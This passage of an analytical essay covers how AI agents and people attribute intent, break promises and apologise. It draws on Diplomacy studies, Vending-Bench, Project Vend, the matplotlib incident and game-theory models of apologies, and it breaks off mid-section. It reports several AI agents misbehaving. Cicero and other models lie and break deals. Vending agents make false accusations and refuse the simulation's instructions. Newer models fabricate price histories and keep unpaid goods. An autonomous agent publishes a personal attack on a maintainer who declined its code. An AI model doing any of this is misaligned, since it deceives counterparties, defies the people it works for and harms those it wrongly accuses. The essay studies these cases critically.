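After Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for, aggressive instructions made no significant difference to how often items sold or at what price. That seems to conflict with the larger competition, where dominance was an advantage, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people. Anthropic measured deals, prices and people's satisfaction, but not what the agents believed about each other.

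### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Researchers have studied broken promises more directly in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate before each round and then all move at once, and no agreement is binding. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), which examined games between people, explains that supporting another player's unit is unmistakable evidence of friendship. According to the paper, the game doesn't mark hostile acts, and simultaneous moves can make them hard to interpret. For example, two allies who send armies to the same province block each other, whether they meant to or not.

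An explanation may not show whether a broken commitment was hostile. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, point out that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake, but that a player who apologises for typing the wrong order may be lying to cover a betrayal. They studied Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy with people. Meta described Cicero as largely honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) documents cases in which it broke deals it had agreed to. Cicero also lied about an innocent absence, giving another player an explanation involving a girlfriend after a technical fault had taken it offline for ten minutes.

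In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when agents punish broken promises. Their agents were not language models. The agents could agree on contracts about their next moves, and these contracts helped them as long as everyone complied. Agents that broke contracts whenever doing so benefited them won two to three times as often as agents that trusted everyone.

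The researchers then tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player who broke a contract with them. Others also tried to reduce that player's chances of winning, and when these agents were in the majority, they beat the contract-breakers. Finally, the researchers tuned a contract-breaker to do as well as possible against six of these agents. It kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts, usually waited until late in the game to break one, and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than its opponents.

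These agents saw every breach without error, so they never punished an innocent player by mistake. Suppose they had misread one kept contract in 100 as a breach. If a partner broke only 0.2% of its contracts, about five in six of its apparent breaches would be false. Punishment lasts for the rest of the game, so after 50 contracts an agent would have about a 40% chance of already punishing a partner that had kept them all. A more effective threat of punishment makes real breaches rarer, so a larger share of the apparent breaches are mistakes.

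*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises made by four language models over eight games of Diplomacy each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in each model's messages, and another checked whether the next orders kept them. The share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2, and depended heavily on the kind of promise.

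| Model | Stay neutral | Defend or not attack | Attack together | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayals and suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order. In the study's main test, 6% to 14% of models' orders were invalid, and support orders were a particular problem. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so their figures include accidents as well as betrayals. Invalid orders are unlikely to explain most of the broken promises, but the study can't show how many they do explain.

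The models also rated one another from ally to enemy after each negotiation, which comes closer to measuring beliefs about intent than anything in the price experiments. But they typically rated a player lower as its army grew, so "enemy" may have meant that the player was dangerous rather than dishonest.

In a separate test, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Sincere apologies and lies both worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Only one model, Mistral Small, played the other side, so other models may be harder to persuade.

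A model may break a promise without intending to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models publicly announced their moves in one-round games and were then free to choose differently. They broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, but mostly their written reasoning showed no sign that they knew they were doing so. The researchers think this looks more like pursuing the best payoff without reflection than like planned deceit. A broken promise is therefore not enough to show that a model set out to mislead its partner, though it is still a reason not to rely on the model's next promise.

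### How charitable an agent should be

A charitable agent assumes good faith when the evidence is unclear. The best argument for charity is that suspicion can prevent deals, and the competition between AI agents gives this argument some support. But that experiment tested warmth, which is mostly about how an agent speaks. An agent can thank a supplier for its patience while suspecting it of lying. None of these experiments varied how readily agents assumed good faith, so the number of deals charity saves is unknown.

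The case against charity is that an agent that believes a false story spends its owner's money, and some agents are easily talked into bad deals. Employees goaded the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the most capable. In the competition by Vaccaro and colleagues, one of the most successful agents at claiming value asked its counterparts to reveal the offers they were prepared to make and used the answers against them.

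Exploitation is also a greater danger for an agent than for a person who negotiates only once. Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. If an agent always pays $11.50 when a supplier mentions the price of steel, suppliers will learn to mention it. Trusting the bracket supplier made sense because only 20% of such increases were in bad faith. Once suppliers learned that the excuse worked, that share could pass 25%, and the buyer would lose money by trusting them.

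Aggressive bargaining can also be profitable even when it loses deals. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specially designed Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, although the other players often rejected them. A rejection probably does less harm in such games, which have several players and more than one round, than in a single negotiation between two parties.

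An agent can avoid much of this trade-off by being charitable about motives and strict about terms. The agent that earned the most points in the competition's rental and job negotiations worked out its limits and priorities in advance and kept its reasoning hidden. Its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating. Liang and Xu recommend that software check the profit on every contract a weaker model is about to accept, which protects the owner whether or not the other side is lying.

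In the bracket example, the agent can say it assumes steel has become more expensive and offer to pay exactly the increase that published prices show. This avoids an accusation that an honest supplier would resent, and it means the agent pays a dishonest supplier only 20 cents more instead of $1.50.

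## Recorded cases in which AI agents accused people

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers had to guess from an agent's moves or offers whether it suspected anyone. In a few recorded incidents, agents wrote their accusations down. These are hard to interpret because language models are trained on many angry letters and can easily write similar ones. An agent believes an accusation, in a modest sense, if the accusation guides what it does next, apart from writing more complaints. Otherwise the agent may only have imitated a complaint.

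### The $2 fee

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine language models, five times each, on running a simulated vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by e-mail from wholesalers, whose replies another model wrote, and told a second program when to fill the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, $2,218 in cash and goods, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days.

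In that run, the agent assumed that its goods had arrived as soon as the delivery date came, but deliveries could come later that day. When the second program found nothing to put in the machine, the agent treated this as a system failure, looked for a support team and wrote to an executive team, neither of which existed. The business would fail if it could not pay the fee for ten days in a row, but the agent thought ten days without sales were enough and announced that the business had closed.

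The agent then saw another $2 leave its account. It concluded that someone was stealing from a closed business, and addressed a report to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It refused the simulation's instruction to carry on. According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, the e-mails never went out.

In fact, the simulation charged $2 a day for as long as it ran, and the business had closed only in the agent's own e-mails. The agent later listed $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack. The two amounts add up to the $500 it started with, so it seems to have counted every fee since the first day as theft, including those charged while the business was open.

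The accusation guided the agent's behaviour, since it stopped working and kept refusing for nearly 700 messages. But its report named no culprit and called the theft automated, so the agent was more clearly wrong about whether the charge was authorized than about anyone's intentions. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, told CBS News that the agent felt it was being scammed, which goes a little further than the transcript. In later messages, the agent cited the laws of physics as proof that the business no longer existed, but by then it was probably just continuing in the style of an official notice.

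The agent did ask about the fee, but asking could not help because the departments it wrote to were imaginary and nobody was there to answer. It could have avoided the episode by checking its inventory again later on the day of the delivery.

### The supplier who had sent the goods

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake about a delivery and blamed a simulated supplier named Adrian Everett. The agent saw that it had paid him and that its inventory was empty, and concluded that he had taken the money and sent nothing. It then e-mailed him every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one message it called his response "deliberately evasive" and demanded $30,926.50: $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of the business.

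Everett had in fact sent the goods. The agent had checked its inventory only once, before they arrived.

This is a much clearer case of misattributed hostility than the $2 fee, because the agent accused a named supplier of acting deliberately. The belief also led the agent to keep paying fees for weeks while goods it could have sold sat in storage. Nobody could have met the one-second deadline, so it makes sense only as an imitation of a threatening letter. The agent could have settled the matter with one query to its own inventory system, without asking Everett.

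Other models misunderstood their deliveries without accusing anyone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, believing it was almost out of money when it still had about half its starting balance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that an e-mail about the delivery was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It realized that the goods had arrived, and it started selling again.

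### How newer models do

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has since released a harder version. It includes late or failed deliveries and suppliers who really do try to take advantage of the agent, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the agent's suspicion is sometimes correct.

Newer models run the business far better. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182. Each average covers five runs, which varied too little for any to have collapsed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run did. But an agent could make a good profit while occasionally accusing a supplier wrongly, so the scores aren't evidence that false accusations have stopped.

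Suppliers now have more reason to be suspicious of the agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A supplier who assumes that a missing payment from such an agent is a technical fault may be wrong.

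The design of a system can also make the original mistake less likely. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which goods arrive before the agent starts its day and a daily report lists what is still in transit, so the agent has little reason to think that a supplier has kept its money. Running the business is still difficult, and four of the five recent models tested did worse than a simple set of stocking rules.

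### The conversation with Sarah

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment from a simulation to a real office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff under the name Claudius. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop. Anthropic reports that on 31 March 2025 the agent mentioned a conversation about restocking with someone at Andon Labs called Sarah. An Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed.

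The agent had made up the conversation but treated it as real. When a contractor denied that it had taken place, the agent became suspicious of Andon Labs and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the same exchanges, it claimed to have signed their contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons, a cartoon family.

Some suspicion would have been reasonable if the conversation had taken place. The agent's mistake was like misperceiving an act, except that no act had occurred.

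There is little evidence that the agent believed Andon Labs meant it harm. Anthropic describes the agent as irked and suspicious, but mentions no search for another contractor. The next morning, the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security team. The threat looks like part of a wider confusion in which the agent wrote as if it were a human shopkeeper. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion.

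The agent also had some real grounds for distrust, though none involved Sarah. Its instructions said it was using e-mail, but it was communicating through Slack, an office messaging service, and Andon Labs was secretly acting as its wholesaler.

The employee had already given the agent the answer and it didn't accept it, so asking a question would not have prevented the threat. The agent needed to search a message log that it could not write to, because its own notes were unreliable. On 1 April they described a meeting with Anthropic's security team, at which the agent supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The agent had invented this meeting too, and nobody had played such a joke. It gave staff this explanation for its confusion and then went back to normal.

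An agent with an unreliable record of its past is also easy to cheat. Graham told CBS News that one of his colleagues got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount. Newer models ran the shop better, but Anthropic still found them naive. The agent seems to have accepted without question a staff member's report of seeing people take items without paying. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were, and tried to hire the staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour.

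### The refused code

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to change matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI agent work on its owner's computer with little supervision. In *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent explained that it had first replaced all 52 uses of a slow function without checking that the replacement worked, and that its code had failed an automatic test almost at once. It later limited the change to three places and measured a 36% time saving. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, then closed the request, commenting that the task was for human contributors.

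The agent saw a refusal with no technical review. It looked up Shambaugh's past work and found that the project had accepted similar improvements from him, including one that saved 25%. It concluded that he was a hypocrite who feared for his own position. The agent then published a post about him that put the refusal down to "insecurity, plain and simple", which Shambaugh quotes in his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). It also linked to the post in a comment on its request, telling Shambaugh, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). The agent listed these steps under the heading "Counterattack" in *Two Hours of War* (2026).

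Shambaugh had been following a matplotlib policy that required a person who understood the change to be involved in any new code. The project required this because AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and says he spent longer describing it than he would have spent making the change, because he wanted them to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine it ran on, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

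The agent was right that Shambaugh had refused its code because it was an AI, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the policy is fair. But the policy called for him to close the request whether or not he felt threatened, so the refusal was almost no evidence of his motives. His own contributions were not evidence of hypocrisy either, since the policy concerned who submitted code and did not forbid speed improvements.

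The agent published an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), dated the same day as the attack. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy. The agent admitted it had crossed a line, gave the correct reason for the refusal, and said it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating. Much of this closely follows what Shambaugh had told it in a reply on the request. The agent called its attack personal and unfair but did not specifically withdraw the claim about Shambaugh's insecurity, and the attack stayed online, which bears on how credible the apology was.

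### The operator's account

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and, in a statement on The Shamblog, described the project as a kind of social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed that their only response to complaints about it was to tell the agent to act more professionally. The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably a slip for "did not".

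OpenClaw agents have a personality file, a page of plain English instructions that they read at the start of each session and can edit. The operator published this agent's file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, to call things out and not to stand down when it was right. Another line was "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The file contained no instruction to attack people, and it included a rule against being an asshole.

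The line about bullying may have mattered most, because an agent that expects people to bully it can easily mistake a routine refusal for bullying. The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had entered the file, so the agent may have added them itself.

### How autonomous the agent was

Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent acted without the operator's direction, 20% likely that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. Activity records on The Shamblog show the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about who had the idea, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any time.

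Shambaugh also points out that the agent apologised and did not attack anyone else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. But the operator's account can't be verified, and the agent's statements are confused. In one comment it said that the operator's advice not to waste time arguing came only after the incident, but it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice.

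Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* took a more sceptical view. It describes an earlier post on the agent's blog that looked like a template, with blanks for a topic and an "interesting finding", and argues that someone had directed the agent to produce dramatic posts, so a careless person was to blame and the outrage was an imitation. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, which partly supports this, since the agent was likely to write about the refusal in any case. Willison thought an agent like this could have acted alone, but an operator could just as easily have prompted it.

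If the agent was only imitating outrage, people who saw malice in it would have made much the same mistake that it made about Shambaugh. Shambaugh wrote that terror was the appropriate response and later called such agents malicious. He also argued that how autonomous they are makes little difference to the people they harm. He seems right about this, because a reader who believes a false accusation thinks less of its target whether or not its author meant it.

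Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This was his impression rather than a survey result, and some of the commenters may have been AI agents too. The pattern is plausible because people who had read only the agent's post knew of the refusal but not the reasons for it. The news site Ars Technica added to the confusion by attributing made-up quotations to Shambaugh, which it later admitted an AI tool had generated.

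### A mistaken belief or a role

The agent acted on its accusation. It searched Shambaugh's record for evidence against him, published what it found, and planned to watch whether he would back down. It dropped the accusation soon after he explained the policy, as someone with a mistaken belief might. But an agent playing an indignant programmer could have done the same, and its personality file more or less described that role.

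The agent's published words aren't enough to determine which it was. Researchers could in principle probe the model's internal activity for suspicion, as Wu and Shi did with Gemma. But the operator had switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which one to examine.

The agent probably would not have attacked Shambaugh if it had asked him one question first. It apologised when he later gave a fuller explanation, though it had dismissed the brief reason in his closing comment and might have dismissed a longer one at that point too. Reading the project's public rules before starting would have been better still, because the agent would have known not to offer the code.

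### How often this happens

These cases became known because they were strange or alarming, so they do not show how often agents make false accusations. Backlund and Petersson chose Haiku's transcripts as some of the clearest and most worrying examples they had. Their paper describes accusations in two of 45 runs but does not report how many of the other runs contained any.

A few runs without an accusation prove little either. Andon Labs gave each of its latest models six runs, and a model that falsely accused someone in one run out of ten would have a 53% chance of completing all six without doing so. A tester would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false accusation from such a model.

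The matplotlib case is even harder to generalize from. Shambaugh wrote that people had already installed software like OpenClaw on hundreds of thousands of computers. One known attack among so many agents could mean that such attacks are very rare, or that other victims never found out or kept quiet. A single attack also doesn't show that the agent had a hostile attribution bias. Showing that would require knowing how it responded to other refusals. It went on offering code to other projects without attacking anyone else.

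A fair count would also need to include correct accusations. Vending-Bench 2 could provide such a count because it has both dishonest suppliers and innocent failures, but its ranking lists only the money each model made.

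## What an apology, an explanation or a payment can prove

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apologised the same day. The situation called for more than an apology, but the agent left its accusation online.

After an accident, the party that caused the harm has to show that the harm was unintended. After a false accusation or an undeserved punishment, the accuser has to withdraw the charge and undo its effects. A single misunderstanding may require both. Suppose a payment service loses a buyer's payment, and the seller publicly calls the buyer a cheat and closes his account. The buyer should explain what happened and pay again. The seller should take back the accusation, tell the people who heard it, and reopen the account. If the buyer only apologises, the seller may take that as a confession.

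People use six main kinds of statement or act to make these repairs.

| | What the party says or does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I did this, it was wrong, and I regret it" | Whether it was deliberate |
| Explanation | "This is what caused it" | Whether the account is true |
| Denial | "It did not happen, or I did not do it" | What did happen |
| Promise | "I will act this way from now on" | Whether the party will keep its word |
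| Compensation | Gives something to make up for the loss | Whether the party admits any fault |
| Retraction | "What I said about you was wrong" | Whether the damage has been undone |

Apologies, explanations and payments often appear together in one message. A supplier who writes "Sorry the parts were late, our van broke down, and we've taken $50 off the bill" has apologised, explained and compensated. Compensation alone is very weak evidence that the payer accepts fault, because a company may pay a customer to end a dispute it believes it would win.

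### Why free words prove little

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. The argument that it can't prove good intent has five steps.

1. The injured party sees the harm but not the intention behind it.
2. Someone who did harm on purpose also wants forgiveness, because it lets him do the same again.
3. Saying sorry costs both kinds of offender the same, which is nothing.
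4. If an apology were enough to earn forgiveness, both kinds would apologise, and the apology would tell the injured party nothing.
5. Forgiveness is worth more to someone who wants a long cooperative relationship than to someone who plans to exploit it. There may therefore be a price that only the first would pay.

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) illustrates the last step with two people who have each stolen a cupcake. One wants to stay on good terms with the cupcake maker for years, so she gains a lot from being forgiven. The other will steal again tomorrow, and will then have to make amends again to be forgiven.

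The earlier example, in which 95 of 140 defections were accidents, illustrates the fourth step. If an apology follows every defection, the probability that a given defection was an accident stays at 0.68. If every accidental defector apologises but only half of the deliberate ones do, an apology raises the probability to 0.81, and silence proves that the defection was deliberate. Even an apology that requires no sacrifice is therefore informative to the extent that deliberate defectors don't offer one.

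Signals that take little effort to send can sometimes be believed because insincere people have no reason to send them. Two captains who tell each other by radio on which side they will pass can believe each other, because neither gains from a collision. Fear of losing credibility can also keep such signals honest. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000) modelled female monkeys that grunt when they approach peacefully. In the model, a monkey that deceives another once is never believed again, so it does better to signal honestly as long as future peace is worth more than one successful attack.

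### A payment that only one defector would make

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*, turned the fifth step into a model. Each round of cooperation is worth b_c to a cooperative partner, and one act of exploitation is worth b_e. Another round follows with probability w. Paying an amount a for an apology then proves good faith if

b_e < a < b_c × w/(1 − w)

The left side is the most an exploiter can gain from exploiting a partner once, so he won't pay more than that. The right side is what the relationship is worth to the cooperative partner, because w/(1 − w) is the expected number of further rounds.

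The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the other player has defected against Bob, and Bob will cooperate again only if he receives a payment. Otherwise he will defect for the rest of the game. After each round, the chance of another is 0.9, so an average of nine more rounds will follow.

- **Ann** defected by accident and wants to go on cooperating. If Bob forgives her, she gets 3 points a round instead of 1, a gain of 18 points over nine rounds.
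- **Carl** defected on purpose. He plans to defect once more and then accept Bob's retaliation. If Bob forgives him, he gets 5 points instead of 1 in the next round, which has a 0.9 chance of happening, so his expected gain is 3.6 points.

| Payment | Ann's net gain | Carl's net gain | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3.6 | Both |
| 3 | 15 | 0.6 | Both |
| 5 | 13 | −1.4 | Only Ann |
| 20 | −2 | −16.4 | Neither |

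A payment of 3 points restores exactly what Bob lost in the round with the defection, but Carl would make it too, because he would gain more than 3 points from being trusted again. Full compensation therefore doesn't always prove good faith. The payment needed to prove it depends on what a cheat could gain next, which may be more than the victim has lost so far.

Bob can find such a payment only if the relationship is likely to last. If the chance of another round is 0.6, the payment must be between 2.4 and 3 points. If the chance is 0.5 or less, no payment works, because forgiveness is then worth at least as much to Carl as to Ann. This fits the theory in *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012), which predicts that apologies are more frequent in long relationships. The theory also predicts more apologies early in a relationship and between well-matched partners.

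The payment shows that Ann values the future, but not that her defection was an accident. Someone who defected on purpose and now regrets it would pay just as readily. Ohtsubo and Watanabe's model allows for this, since the hidden fact can be either that the harm was accidental or that the offender has sincerely repented.

To prove an accident, a party needs an explanation that the other side can check. A VoxEU column on the economics of apologies calls "it wasn't my fault" perhaps the least effective apology because it is the easiest to say, but adds that it could work if backed by proof that is hard to fake. A supplier could use a carrier's tracking record as such proof if the supplier can't alter it. The German soldier who blamed the Prussian artillery had only his unit's past conduct to support him.

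### How people respond to costly apologies

If the offender's sacrifice itself persuades people, it should do so even when the victim receives nothing. Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested this in three experiments. In the first, participants imagined that someone had wronged them and then apologised, with or without a gift. An apology with a gift might seem sincere only because the gift pleases the victim, so in the second experiment the offender accepted an inconvenience instead, such as cancelling a part-time job to apologise as soon as possible.

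In the third experiment, participants learned that a partner, who was in fact fictitious, had given them only 200 of 1,000 yen and then apologised. Some participants learned that the partner had paid a fee, none of which went to them, to send the apology. In all three experiments, people judged the costly apology more sincere. In the third, those who received it also refrained from sending the partner a complaint.

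An apology can seem sincere without earning forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Watanabe note that forgiveness also depends on the value of the relationship and how much a second offence would hurt. Earlier research suggested that after an accident, a costly apology seemed more sincere than a free one but did no more to promote forgiveness. In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi did not replicate that pattern with imaginary accidental, ambiguous or malicious offences, though cost still mattered more for perceived sincerity than for forgiveness.

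*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test, which involved 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. In some cases, especially when the company apologised repeatedly, an apology was worse than none. A likely reason is that customers take an apology as a promise, and another late ride breaks it. A coupon also makes the next trip cheaper, so its success doesn't show that customers took it as proof of good faith.

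But words alone often work better than the five-step argument implies. Yeo and Zhuo (2020), in *The Role of Apologies in Sustaining Cooperation*, had people repeatedly choose how much to contribute to a shared fund. When players could say "I am sorry" privately to members of their group, contributions rose by 0.37 standard deviations, and when they could say it publicly, by 0.61. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, report that people who have breached a stranger's trust often regain it with only promises and apologies.

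Other experiments with repeated games have had mixed results on how much an apology's cost matters. Ohtsubo and Watanabe cite one in which free apologies had little effect and another in which they helped slightly, but less than costly ones. Ho found that free apologies helped and that the size of the cost made no significant difference. Ohtsubo and Watanabe suggest that the rules of each game affected how much players could gain by forgiving. Players with much to gain and little to lose may accept even an apology they doubt.

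Another explanation, from Ho's theory, is that people can punish an apology that later proves false. Ohtsubo and Watanabe are sceptical, because someone who lets the first offence pass while threatening to punish the second has just shown that he would rather not punish. The threat is more believable if other people enforce it. *Words are not Wind* (2023) models a prisoner's dilemma in which players promise to cooperate only if the other player promises too, and everyone can see who keeps such promises. Their reputations are enough to sustain cooperation without any institution to enforce the promises.

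### Apology and forgiveness in evolving populations

Evolutionary models can show whether a habit of apologising would survive among people who exploit it. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) simulated 100 players who could agree to cooperate for a whole game, which lasted ten rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and the partner gained 2. A player who defected had to give the partner 4 points, and the agreement ended.

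Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game once an agreement had broken down, even though noise caused some of the breaches. The researchers then let a player who had defected preserve the agreement by apologising and paying the partner a set amount.

When this payment was less than 1 point, players who defected in every round and apologised each time took over, because each defection saved them 1 point and they paid less than that to apologise. Cooperation fell below the level without apologies. When the payment was above 1 point, honest apologisers did best and cooperation rose. They did especially well when the payment was below the 4-point penalty for breaking the agreement. With 10% noise, apologising remained the best policy up to a payment of about 7 points. Above that, defecting for the rest of the game was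 again more successful.

In another version, players chose how much to offer for their own mistakes and how much to demand for other players' mistakes. Demanding more than one offered was always a losing strategy. Two players who did this would reject each other's apologies, so the first mistake would end their agreement.

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* reports that apologies were uncommon between players who had made no prior commitment to each other, especially when apologising was costly.

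Rosenstock and O'Connor studied apologies whose sincerity can be partly verified, for example because people can recognize real guilt. In their model, apologizers lose some of their payoff, and the victim does not receive it. They varied the size of this loss and the chance that a faker's apology succeeds, and measured how many starting populations evolved to consist of sincere apologizers. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and games lasted 20 rounds on average.

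The best price tested was 0.4 points when fakers succeeded 95% of the time and 0.2 points when they succeeded 90% of the time. When fakes were easier to detect, any price made sincere apology less likely to evolve, because honest players paid for proof they didn't need. Requiring payment for an apology therefore makes sense mainly when a false apology looks just like a real one, as it usually does in a short written message.

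### Stating an intention in a noisy game

These models show when false apologies would spread, but not how often real people lie about their intentions. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) measured how often people lie in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, in which 312 people at the University of Nottingham played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Noise reversed one move in eight, and each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Some players also had to send a message with every move saying which move they had chosen. They could lie at no cost, and noise never changed a message.

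The returns to cooperation were either high or low. In both versions a lone cooperator lost 2 points and mutual defection gave both players 0. With high returns, mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and a lone defector got 4. With low returns, these payoffs were 1 and 3.

| | High returns, no messages | High returns, messages | Low returns, no messages | Low returns, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
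| Cooperation in the first round | 47% | 60% | 39% | 28% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 33% | 44% | 25% | 21% |
| Honest messages | – | 78% | – | 68% |

Messages increased cooperation when returns were high. When returns were low, messages seem to have reduced cooperation in the first round, but the smaller fall over all rounds could easily be due to chance. The published version, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg, 2017), states more firmly that messages reduced overall cooperation. The researchers suggest that claims of good intent may have made players more suspicious when nobody had a good self-interested reason to cooperate.

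Most messages were honest, but that didn't make excuses believable. Players who cooperated almost always said so. Nearly all the lies came from players who defected and claimed to have cooperated, which is also what an innocent player would say after an accident. When a player saw a defection along with a message claiming cooperation, the defection was accidental only 24% of the time with high returns and 8% with low returns.

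The claim was still informative. Judging by the reported cooperation rates, accidents made up about 10% of all visible defections when returns were high and about 4% when returns were low. The claim therefore at least doubled the probability that a defection was an accident, but that probability started so low that the excuse was usually false.

Players took account of this. When returns were high, they cooperated and said so after 33% of defections that came with a claim of good intent, compared with 14% when returns were low. They also considered what the partner had done in the previous round. If the partner had cooperated then and said so, players with high returns forgave the defection 52% of the time. If the partner had defected then while claiming to cooperate, they forgave it only 16% of the time. Partners who had cooperated in the previous round but now admitted to defecting were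 forgiven 32% of the time, so the excuse helped but the record mattered more.

Believing an excuse lowered players' earnings when it was false and raised them when it was true. When returns were high, some players always opened with cooperation and an honest message. They earned 0.18 points a round less than other players when their partner opened with a false claim, and 0.30 points more when the partner's opening defection was a real accident. They met 33 liars and 20 honest partners, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out.

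When returns were low, players who always defected while claiming to cooperate earned the most, averaging 0.39 points a round, compared with 0.25 for those who always defected and admitted it. Yet about 30% of players used the honest strategy and 17% the dishonest one, which suggests that many people dislike lying even when it would earn them more.

Unlike apologies, these messages could not respond to harm the players had caused or offer to make up for it, because players wrote them when they chose their moves, before they knew whether noise would occur.

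### Apologies between language models

*From Apology to Action*, a paper dated November 2026, reports what GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did after apologising. In each trial, two copies of the same model were told how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. They then saw each other's messages and chose their next moves.

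The study has 8,640 records, each covering one pair of agents. In 480 of them the agents knew only the last round, and in 7,680 they also knew what had happened and who had apologised in the round before. In the remaining 480, an agent that apologised could also take on some of the other agent's penalty points.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. When Mistral knew only the last round, it apologised every time its partner had exploited it. Claude's apologies depended heavily on earlier ones. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if only Claude had.

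The table shows what happened after an agent exploited its partner and apologised. The columns for free apologies come from the first two sets of records, and the columns for compensation come from the third, which included 30 such cases per model.

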